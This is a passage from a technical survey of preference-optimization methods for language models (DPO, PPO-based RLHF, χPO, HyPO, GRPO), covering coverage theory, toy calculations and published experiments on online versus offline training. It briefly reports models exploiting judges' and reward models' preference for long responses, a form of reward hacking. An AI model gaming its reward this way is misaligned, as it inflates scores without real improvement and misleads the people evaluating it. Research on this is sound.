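Among models of the same size, neither of the usual training statistics, the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, was related to the win rate. Correcting for response length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models were exploiting more than the judge's preference for long summaries.

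According to that paper, the decline happens because a model can minimize the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to a response that no annotator has compared, as in the earlier three-response example. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so there are far more uncompared responses that could receive this probability.

The paper also argues that a fall in the average log-ratio of preferred responses doesn't by itself show that DPO is doing harm. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first. If the reference model reproduces their distribution well, this average is approximately −KL(π_ref‖π), which must become negative as soon as training changes the model. In the paper's experiments, win rates first rose as the average fell, and declined only later.

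Azar and colleagues partly predicted these results in 2023, when they warned that DPO's regularization could fail when labels are unanimous. Their argument did not imply that quality would peak within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, which researchers discovered through training runs.

### A stronger penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak when the reward estimate is wrong, even if the objective is optimized perfectly. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL-penalized optimum can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. Adding a χ² penalty lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R/β = 10, the limit drops from about 22,000 to about 11.

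The usual derivation still works with the combined penalty and changes only the score of each response in DPO's formula. The new method, χPO, replaces DPO's score of β log z with β(z + log z), where z = π/π_ref. It also clips very large gaps between scores.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. One, which we can call the safe response, has a reference probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two are rare, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The fourth is common and has a reward of 0. With little data, annotators may never see the rare responses, and a reward model that can't tell them apart may swap their rewards. The table works this out for rare responses with a probability of 5% each and β = 0.2, assuming that the swap happens and that training is exact:

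| | Safe | Rare, good | Rare, bad | Common, bad | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.436 | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.029 | 0.222 |
| χPO | 0.697 | 0.017 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.365 |

DPO makes the model worse than the reference model, while χPO makes it better. DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data, so displacement can occur at the exact optimum of the loss, and better optimization would not prevent it. Comparing the two methods at equal β favors χPO, since raising β to about 0.55 would lift DPO's average reward to 0.335. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's disadvantage persists as the dataset grows, because no β then protects DPO from the wrong reward without also regularizing it too strongly to learn.

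Their main theorem compares χPO with any other policy π'. With a suitable β, and leaving out logarithms and some constants, the average reward of χPO falls short of that of π' by at most

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where n is the number of preference pairs and C measures how well the reference model covers the responses of π'. The guarantee for DPO instead depends on the worst coverage of any policy the network can represent, which is usually hopeless. χPO can therefore compete with any well-covered policy even if the data say nothing useful about the rest.

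The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, pairs drawn from the reference model, and a network that can represent the optimum. It also assumes exact optimization, so it does not cover a run that stops early or goes wrong before reaching the optimum. The factor e^(2R) is over 22,000 for R = 5, and the best β depends on quantities that a developer can't observe. Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO only on TL;DR summarization, so the support for χPO is mainly theoretical.

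Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO combined with supervised fine-tuning can fail on examples like the one above when the set of available policies is not convex. Earlier guarantees for the combination required convexity, meaning that any mixture of two available policies is also available, which is not true of language models. Razin and colleagues found that the added supervised fine-tuning term did protect refusals, so it appears to help with some forms of displacement without offering general protection from overoptimization.

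According to Huang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues had already shown in 2023, for simple linear models, that PPO and DPO both depend on the data covering every policy. This implied that both methods would have trouble when the data had poor coverage, but it didn't predict which would do better.

### Does a bad reference model break the equivalence?

Yang and colleagues trace the problem to the equivalence between DPO and RLHF, which they say holds only if the RLHF optimum favours the preferred response in every pair. This condition easily fails when the reference model is poor.

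Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the other response 0.9, the reward gap is 1, and β = 1. At the RLHF optimum, the reward gap multiplies the odds of the preferred response by e, from 1:9 to about 2.72:9. The preferred response then has a probability of 0.232, and the other response has 0.768.

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. With a reward gap of 1, annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. DPO's average loss over these labels is 0.693 at the reference model and falls to its minimum, 0.582, at the RLHF optimum. Moving past that point until the model gives both responses equal probability would raise the loss to 0.696, because the loss on the 27% of labels that favour the worse response would then be large.

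Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimum favours. Their proof that the condition is necessary instead starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the probability of the preferred response slightly, and shows that the DPO loss falls. But the calculation leaves out the 27% of labels that favour the other response. It also never uses the assumption that the condition fails, so the same argument would show that the methods differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

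The argument does apply to a dataset with one label per pair, but RLHF's reward model also diverges on such a dataset, as noted earlier. In an appendix, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO returns the RLHF policy for whatever reward best fits the labels, even when annotators disagree. The proof holds whichever response the reference model favours. Yang and colleagues compare DPO on one-sided labels with RLHF on the true reward.

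If this result is a weakness, it is a weakness of the shared objective, because the penalty keeps the model close to a badly wrong reference under both methods. Any β below 0.455 would make the preferred response the more likely one. A developer who wants the better response to be more likely in every pair, regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns, needs a different objective.

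Yang and colleagues offer one, which they call constrained preference optimization (unrelated to the reference-free CPO mentioned earlier). It subtracts an extra margin from the DPO score gap:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the example, γ = 0.108 is just enough to make the two responses equally likely. The formula can't work literally for real text, because a 200-token response with an average token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, which would make the margin enormous.

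They report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure mostly reflects which response has the higher total probability under the reference model, and that depends heavily on length. The log-probability gaps have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward contributes 0.20 on average. That corresponds to an average reward gap of 0.02. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap that small would mean that annotators choose the better response only 50.5% of the time, so these rewards are evidently not on the scale the theory requires.

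The experiments are more useful as a test of DPO's robustness. Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for the constrained method. With the original reference model and an older judge, the constrained method led by only 26.6% to 25.1%.

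These results support the claim that DPO has trouble escaping a bad starting point, and the gradient explains why. If the reference model favours the rejected response in a pair by 47 units of log-probability (about one standard deviation) and β = 0.1, the gradient weight σ(−m) falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.009 by the time the two responses are equally likely under the policy, so learning on that pair has almost stopped.

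However, Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler fix, and its result casts doubt on the proposed cause. They treated every negative reference gap as zero, so that DPO's target never ranked the rejected response first. This scored 23.9%, ten points below the constrained method under the same judge. The larger margins probably account for much of the gain. None of the experiments included RLHF, so they can't show whether RLHF would have done better with the same spoiled reference models.

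## Training on the model's own responses: online against offline methods

PPO generates new responses throughout training, while standard DPO uses only the responses in its dataset. The shared-optimum theorems assume that the data connect all the responses that matter, which makes this difference irrelevant. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption and studied how much of the space of possible responses each method's data must cover. Unlike the shared-optimum theorems, their results rank the methods.

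### Global and partial coverage

Song and colleagues assume that the responses in the preference pairs come from the reference model, and they measure coverage by the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means that this ratio never exceeds some constant, C_global, for any possible policy. One possible policy always gives the reference model's rarest response, so C_global must be at least one divided by that response's probability. In the earlier three-response example, this minimum is 1/0.2 = 5. For real text, where responses can have probabilities around 10⁻⁶⁰, it is at least about 10⁶⁰. Partial coverage requires the ratio to stay within a constant, C_partial, only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

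A small example shows why DPO needs global coverage. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. A and B both have a reward of zero, so the optimum is the reference model. Now suppose the implicit rewards that DPO learns for A and B are each only 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives A and B a probability of 0.452 each, and the remaining 0.095 has to go to C. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the reference model never produces C. The DPO loss does not penalize this, because C is not in the data. Song and colleagues designed their counterexample to avoid the large reward errors or unanimous annotators that earlier ones needed.

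A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be large but finite. If C's reference probability were 10⁻⁶⁰, the divergence would be about 13 nats.

RLHF can't drift this far if its learned rewards are bounded. On its own objective, the RLHF optimum scores at least as well as the reference model, which has no penalty. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the reward it gains. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the KL divergence is at most 2R/β, and RLHF needs coverage only of policies within that distance. Leaving out constant factors, Song and colleagues obtain

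$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}})\lesssim C_{\mathrm{partial}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where J is the KL-penalized objective with the true rewards, and ε is the mean squared error of the implicit or learned reward on the reference model's responses. C_partial is never larger than C_global, so at equal ε RLHF's guarantee is at least as good as DPO's. The theory also suggests a condition that experimenters can vary: DPO should fall further behind as its data become narrower.

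The ranking depends on the limit on rewards. If the reward model could give C an unlimited score, RLHF would choose C as well. Song and colleagues reply that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while nothing similar limits DPO's implicit rewards. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it could discard every policy further than 2R/β from the reference model. Because the ranking depends on this limit, it doesn't conflict with the proof that the two methods tie when the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that DPO can.

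The constants are of little use for real text. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.2, the limit on KL divergence is 10 nats. A policy can stay within that limit while moving 7% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, which makes the response about 7 × 10⁵⁸ times as likely. C_partial is therefore enormous too. The exact RLHF optimum raises probabilities far less than the theorem allows, because the limit given earlier caps the increase at a factor of about 22,000.

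DPO may also not need global coverage of responses. In an example from Song and colleagues, rewards depend linearly on features of the responses. The data never contain the best response, but they cover its features, and DPO can correctly raise the best response's probability while lowering that of both responses in the training pairs. If rewards for real text depend on features that many responses share, a modest dataset could cover those features.

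Sampling can also change DPO's optimum if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO still has a single optimum in this case when sampling covers every response, but the optimum has no closed form and generally depends on which responses the annotators compared. Drawing new responses during training would therefore change the optimum, even with unlimited data.

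### Adding an online penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues turned their theory into a method, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from responses the model generates during training. These responses need no labels, so HyPO uses no reward model.

| | Starting model | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR win rate, Pythia 1.4B | – | 42.2 | 46.4 |
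| KL divergence | – | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| TL;DR win rate, Pythia 2.8B | – | 44.4 | 50.5 |
| KL divergence | – | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled, Llama 3 8B | 26.0 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3 8B | 8.10 | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The summarization figures average three runs. HyPO's lead at 2.8B is well outside the variation between runs, and its lead at 1.4B is about two standard errors. On MT-Bench, HyPO only avoided the drop in score that DPO caused. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rates on TL;DR were still lower than those published for PPO.

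Before Song and colleagues ran the test, the theory implied that an online penalty would help, so this is a successful advance prediction. However, the test does not isolate the effect of where the penalty applies, because HyPO has two penalties and DPO has one. A larger β might have given DPO part of the same benefit.

Song and colleagues cite several experiments that had already found that online methods performed better, and they offer coverage as an explanation. The ranking of RLHF above DPO was therefore not predicted in advance.

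### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran one of those experiments for *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They wanted to know why DPO led academic benchmarks when the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used reinforcement learning with a reward model.

They first proved that every solution PPO can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, while DPO has further solutions that PPO can't reach. The second part holds only if the reference model gives some response a probability of exactly zero. Otherwise, as noted earlier, both methods have the same set of solutions and differ only in which solution training finds. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, the reward model and DPO both overrated responses missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO's penalty kept such responses unlikely.

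The main experiments covered dialogue, safety and programming. They included iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates new responses, labels them with a reward model or test cases, and trains on the resulting pairs.

| | Fine-tuned only | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness score on the same task | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
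| Dialogue reward, Llama 2 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

On the safety task, DPO's performance depended heavily on its data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, DPO produced safe responses 55.4% of the time, while PPO reached 99.5%. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference dataset, DPO's rate rose to 71.8% and PPO's hardly changed. The gap shrank as the data came closer to what the model would write, as coverage theory implies, although the extra fine-tuning also trained the model directly to be safe. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised DPO's rate to 95.8% but made the model considerably less helpful.

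Iterative DPO closed the safety gap and about 60% of the gap in dialogue reward, which suggests that much of PPO's advantage on those tasks came from training on fresh responses. On programming problems, it made the model worse. Xu and colleagues used test cases to label the programming responses, so noisy labels can't be the main cause. But when the model failed to solve a problem, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. The model may therefore have learned to distinguish human code from its own code, instead of correct code from incorrect code.

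PPO's performance depended heavily on its implementation. On the introductory APPS problems, the basic version scored 18.0%, less than half the fine-tuned model's score. Normalizing the advantages (each response's reward relative to the expected reward) raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the trained model raised it to 44.4%. If only the basic version had been tested, iterative DPO would have ranked far above PPO. Because its reference model moved, the best version of PPO did not optimize the objective in the shared-optimum theorems. At 7B, even this version scored slightly below supervised fine-tuning on APPS.

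In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a more tightly controlled comparison. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts. Neither method could therefore gain an advantage from extra labelled data.

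PPO averaged higher than DPO across 11 benchmarks on all five datasets, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain the gains on reasoning. The dataset mattered much more than the algorithm. DPO averaged 54.7 with the worst dataset and 61.0 with the best.

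These results contradict the prediction that PPO and DPO would perform equally well, although PPO's lead was small in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. The results can't show why PPO did better, because it differs from DPO in its loss, its use of a reward model and its training on responses the model generates during training.

### The same loss with different samples

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in loss by using IPO for both kinds of training. The paper came from largely the same group that proposed GPO. The offline runs trained on a fixed dataset. The online runs trained on pairs generated by the current model, and a preference model fitted to the same fixed dataset chose the preferred response in each pair. As in the group's earlier work, an 11-billion-parameter model provided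 the ground-truth judgments.

With policies of 770 million parameters, online training did better at equal KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Tang and colleagues tuned the offline runs but used one group of settings for all the online runs, so unequal tuning can't explain the result. They then tested five possible causes:

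| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Train offline on everything an online run generated, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online model | Slightly better than the starting model |
| The preference model judges pairs more accurately than the policy | Compare each policy's accuracy with its win rate | It was more accurate, but more accurate offline policies did not write better responses |
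| A pairwise loss suits offline data badly | Fine-tune on the winner of each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly but did not close |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the online run's data in its original order reproduces the run exactly, so any loss of quality after shuffling must come from the change in order. Quality fell only when the data was heavily shuffled. The benefit of online data therefore comes largely from training each version of the model on its own responses.

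This counts against the idea that offline training only needs a wider range of responses. It doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theorem, which requires data covering every policy that the offline run might drift towards, including ones the online run never visited. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the data, so it can't explain this result either. Matching the coverage of the online data worked better in other settings. When training simply imitated the winners, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, and with larger policies it came closer to matching online training on two of three tasks.

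Tang and colleagues also varied the source of the responses and found that offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs of better responses from later models helped less, probably because the starting model was unlikely to write anything like them.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes the simplest remedy, which is to draw each new batch of pairs from the current model and apply the ordinary DPO loss. The paper notes that earlier theories relied on complicated objectives and didn't explain why this simple change already helps so much. Its explanation, which also came after the experiments, is that coverage improves as the model does.

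### How fresh the responses need to be

By 2025, many developers had replaced PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO trains an additional network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect for a prompt. GRPO instead draws a group of responses to the prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with versions of DPO that differed in how often the model generating the responses was updated. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on responses from a separate copy of the model. They never updated this copy in offline DPO, but updated it after every training step in online DPO and after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO. All the methods used the same rewards, which came from a program that checks answers for math and an existing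 reward model for chat. GPT-4o judged the chat benchmarks below.

| | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
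| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The offline pairs also came from the starting model, so they differed from the model's own responses only as training changed it. Even so, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on MATH500 and by 23 on AlpacaEval 2. Online DPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on both math benchmarks, which is within the margin of error. On Arena-Hard, GRPO led by 3.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge and trailed by 5.1 with an older GPT-4 model.

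Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments are the best available evidence on whether the gain comes from fresh data or from the reinforcement learning algorithm. In these experiments, nearly all of it came from fresh data. Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiments support this conclusion. It may not extend to every task, since Lanchantin and colleagues used only one starting model and did not test programming, where Xu and colleagues had found the largest advantage for PPO.

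Responses need not come from the latest version of the model. In math, updating the generator every 100 steps worked as well as updating it every step. Less frequent updates make training more efficient because many machines can generate responses in parallel. In chat, an interval of 100 steps made training unstable. The chat dataset had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 steps were already a full pass through it.

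Online training also had side effects. DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and the researchers had to adjust the optimizer to prevent this. In math, keeping the reference model fixed increased the risk that responses would become extremely short. In chat, responses grew longer as the model exploited the reward model's bias toward length. Online DPO training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

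### Is GRPO secretly DPO?

*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) suggests that online DPO and GRPO should perform equally well. Its argument is clearest when every response is either right or wrong.

Suppose a share p of the responses in a group is correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, p, from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Multiplying the advantages by the gradients of the responses' log-probabilities and averaging over the group gives

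$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\big(\bar g_{+}-\bar g_{-}\big)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average gradients for correct and wrong responses. As shown earlier, a DPO step on one pair is β σ(−m)(g_w − g_l), where m is the pair's margin. Both methods push good responses up and bad ones down, and differ only in the weight. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the same relation for binary rewards, provided that GRPO doesn't clip its updates.

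The result is better described as a similarity than an equivalence, partly because DPO and GRPO weight the gradients differently. DPO's weight depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, which lets training settle at the RLHF optimum. GRPO's weight depends only on the success rate. Wu and colleagues leave out GRPO's KL penalty because they regard it as just regularization, but without it GRPO keeps updating the model until every sampled response is correct, so the two methods have different optima. Different weights can also make sums of the same gradients point in different directions. In addition, the paper defines a contrastive loss so broadly that, by the same algebra, the definition includes a basic policy gradient method that subtracts any fixed baseline between 0 and 1.

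The idea that GRPO works by contrasting good responses with bad ones led to a useful prediction, that two responses per prompt should be enough even though a group of two gives a very poor estimate of the average reward. Wu and colleagues report that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time. Group size does affect how prompts are weighted. On average, groups of two weight each prompt by p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it, while very large groups weight it by the square root of that. With groups of two, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets 4% of the weight of one it solves half the time, compared with 20% for very large groups.

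The experiment shows that small groups can be enough, but it doesn't compare GRPO with DPO. Li compared the two in 2026, in the Qwen 2.5 experiments described earlier. At 1.5B parameters, GRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K and DPO scored 49.1%. Li calls this 8.9-point lead a partial contradiction of Wu and colleagues' theory.

But the two runs differed in more than the loss. GRPO drew four new responses to each prompt and received a reward for each one, while DPO trained on fixed pairs and learned only which response in a pair was better. GRPO also had no KL penalty. Wu and colleagues describe GRPO as an online counterpart of DPO, so their argument concerns updates made from the same responses. A gap between online GRPO and offline DPO is compatible with that argument, and Tang and colleagues had found such gaps even when the online and offline methods used the same loss.

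A fair test would give both losses the same fresh responses, rewards, reference model and penalty. Lanchantin and colleagues came closer to this than Li did and found a near-tie. They also tried a version of DPO that pairs every correct response with every wrong one, and a loss that combines this version with GRPO. Neither substantially changed the results in math.

GRPO's lead over DPO in Li's experiments also depends on the model size, the benchmark and the version of GRPO. At 0.5B, GRPO scored 32.5% and DPO 34.0%. Li did not run GRPO at 3B or 7B. On MATH, the 1.5B models were nearly tied. Two GRPO variants that define the loss over whole responses instead of tokens scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K at 1.5B, so the choice between versions of GRPO mattered more than the choice between GRPO and DPO.

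GRPO does not strictly require fresh responses either. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* derives this type of update without assuming that the data come from the current model. The label "online" therefore describes how developers usually run GRPO more than it describes the formula.

### What developers use

Published recipes include both online and offline training. Ivison and colleagues report that Tülu 2, Zephyr and Mixtral-Instruct were trained with DPO, and Llama 2 Chat with supervised fine-tuning and PPO. According to Lanchantin and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, was trained with GRPO at scale, both on problems with checkable answers and on other tasks. The later Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 recipes, mentioned at the start, still use DPO.

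These choices don't show which method produces better models, because developers rarely publish a version of the same model trained with the other method. Developers also have to consider training time. In Li's experiments at 1.5B parameters, GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning.

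## Model capacity and limited data: when a separate reward model helps

In several of the online experiments, a reward model labeled the fresh responses. It was fitted to the same preference pairs that offline DPO used, so it added no human judgments. To explain why it can still help, researchers have examined whether the policy and the reward model differ in what they can represent and in how many preference pairs they need.

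### Four cases with unlimited data

Shi and colleagues isolate the effect of model capacity by assuming unlimited preference pairs and exact optimization. They score each trained model on the KL-penalized objective, computed with the true rewards.

| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy can't represent the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Tie | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
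| Reward model can't represent the true reward | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either method can win |

The tie again follows from the shared-optimum result. To see how RLHF can do better, suppose responses A and B have reward 1 and C has reward 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β = 0.1. The policy has one adjustable number, u, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^u, e^(−u) and 1. It can make C rare only by favouring one of the good responses over the other.

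DPO fits this policy to equal numbers of all three comparisons. Raising u improves the fit to labels that prefer A to C, but it worsens the fit to labels that prefer B to C and breaks the tie between A and B. The loss is lowest at u = 0, so DPO returns the reference model, which scores 0.667. RLHF first learns the correct rewards, then looks for the best available policy. It raises u to about 10 and almost always answers A, which scores 0.890. Always answering B would do equally well. An unrestricted policy could score 0.959.

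Now suppose the reward model is restricted instead, so that C's score always lies halfway between A's and B's. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimize and returns the reference model. DPO, with an unrestricted policy, reaches 0.959.

If neither network is adequate, the methods perform equally well when the sets of functions the networks can represent match. When one set is larger, regardless of which, Shi and colleagues construct some examples in which RLHF wins and others in which it loses. A more capable reward model can therefore hurt RLHF, although in their example it does so by only about 0.000005.

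### When online DPO beats both methods

Shi and colleagues also study a version of online DPO that draws pairs from the current model and receives a true preference label for each pair, without a reward model. This version can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the reward and policy classes match but contain neither the true reward nor the optimal policy.

Suppose the same restricted policy has β = 1 and u between −2 and 2, and the rewards for A, B and C are 24, 12 and 0. The policy can rank A above C only by ranking B below C, even though B is labeled better than C. With equal numbers of each comparison, offline DPO reaches a compromise at u = 0.76, where A has a probability of 0.59. RLHF with a matching reward model reaches the same policy. In online training, B appears less often as u rises, so the comparison of B with C loses influence. Training then continues to the limit of u = 2,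 where A's probability is 0.87, and the objective rises from 15.6 to 20.3. Online DPO has an extra advantage here because it gets true labels for its new responses, while RLHF uses only the original pairs.

Fresh labels don't always help. Shi and colleagues find by numerical calculation that when the policy model is too weak but the reward model is not, online DPO can end up at the same poor solution as offline DPO. This happens even with a sampling scheme that brings online DPO's updates closer to those of RLHF.

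### What a policy has to learn from limited data

A language model writes one token at a time, so DPO has to translate preferences between whole responses into changes in the probability of each token. At the optimum, the change for a token depends on the value of the text up to and including that token:

$$v(y_{1:t}\mid x)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

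The average is over the ways the reference model might finish the response, so the value depends on both the reward and which completions the reference model tends to produce.

Suppose β = 1 and a two-token response earns a reward of 2 if its second token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reference model gets the second token right half the time after the first token P, but only 10% of the time after Q. The value of P is then log(0.5e² + 0.5) = 1.43, and the value of Q is 0.49. A reward model can ignore the first token, but the optimal policy has to raise the probability of P relative to Q. Setting the probability of any other first token also requires information about how the reference model would continue. Swamy and colleagues make a similar point when they describe the token scores of a DPO-trained model as a value function, which is often more complex than the reward.

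Shi and colleagues base a theorem on another two-token task, in which each token has d numerical features. The reward depends on only k of the first token's features, plus one feature of the full response whose weight both methods know in advance. The reward model therefore has to find k weights among d, and a penalty on the total size of the weights helps it keep the others at zero. DPO's weights for the first token must also include the value of what is likely to follow, which can involve all d features. With n preference pairs, the mean squared errors in the learned reward gaps satisfy

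$$\text{reward model: } O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}\right),\qquad \text{DPO: } \Omega\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)$$

The first expression is an upper bound and the second a lower bound, and each leaves out an unstated constant. The table therefore shows how the two bounds scale, not actual errors, for d = 1,000 and k = 5:

| Preference pairs | √(k log d / n) | d/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 1.000 |
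| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 29,000 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 |

If the constants were equal, the theorem would guarantee the reward model an advantage up to about 29,000 pairs. If the reward model's constant were ten times as large as DPO's, the crossover would fall to about 290 pairs. The guaranteed advantage might then disappear, because the lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d. The guarantee becomes more secure as d grows while k stays small. Past the crossover, the reward model doesn't fall behind DPO, since fitting it without the penalty also gives an error of order d/n.

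For the quality of the trained policy, the upper bound for RLHF weakens to the fourth root of (k log d)/n, multiplied by a factor that depends on the data. With all constants and factors set to one, this weaker bound lowers the crossover to about 3,000 pairs.

The lower bound also assumes that all of DPO's weights are unknown. But in this task, the part that comes from the value function depends only on the features and the reference model, both of which the developer has. By a lemma in the same paper, an estimator that computed that part first and penalized only the rest would match the reward model's rate. The theorem is therefore better evidence about ordinary DPO than about every method that trains a policy directly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) object in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the theorem also requires an unusual form of reward model and an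 estimation method tailored to one particular reward.

### Tests on GPT-2 and earlier results

Shi and colleagues tested their cases on GPT-2-large, an older 774-million-parameter model, using prompts from a safety dataset and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, but worse when only the reward model was weak or both were. When both networks were strong, RLHF pulled ahead as the researchers scaled up the rewards. This also follows from their analysis of online DPO, whose loss resembles the RLHF objective less closely when rewards are large.

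These results match the theory, but the experiments varied more than the reward model's capacity. With a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward. The weak reward model was trained on a fixed dataset, while online DPO received the true reward's preferences on every new pair. The experiments didn't include a full-capacity reward model trained on the same dataset, so they can't show how much of RLHF's shortfall came from limited capacity. They also replaced PPO with a regression loss that makes implicit reward gaps match the reward model's gaps, so the results don't include PPO's own optimization problems.

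A separate experiment tested the finite-data result with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. When pairs were scarce, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, for both helpfulness-style and safety labels. This supports the theorem's prediction about which method learns better from limited data, but it doesn't test the formulas for the two rates.

Shi and colleagues also cite several published comparisons as support, but they fitted their cases to these results after publication. Since the framework allows either method to win when both networks are inadequate, it can fit almost any outcome unless someone measures capacity beforehand. For example, they attribute DPO's lead over PPO on film reviews to a weak reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO also beat a version of PPO trained on the true scores, so a weak reward model can't be the whole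 explanation.

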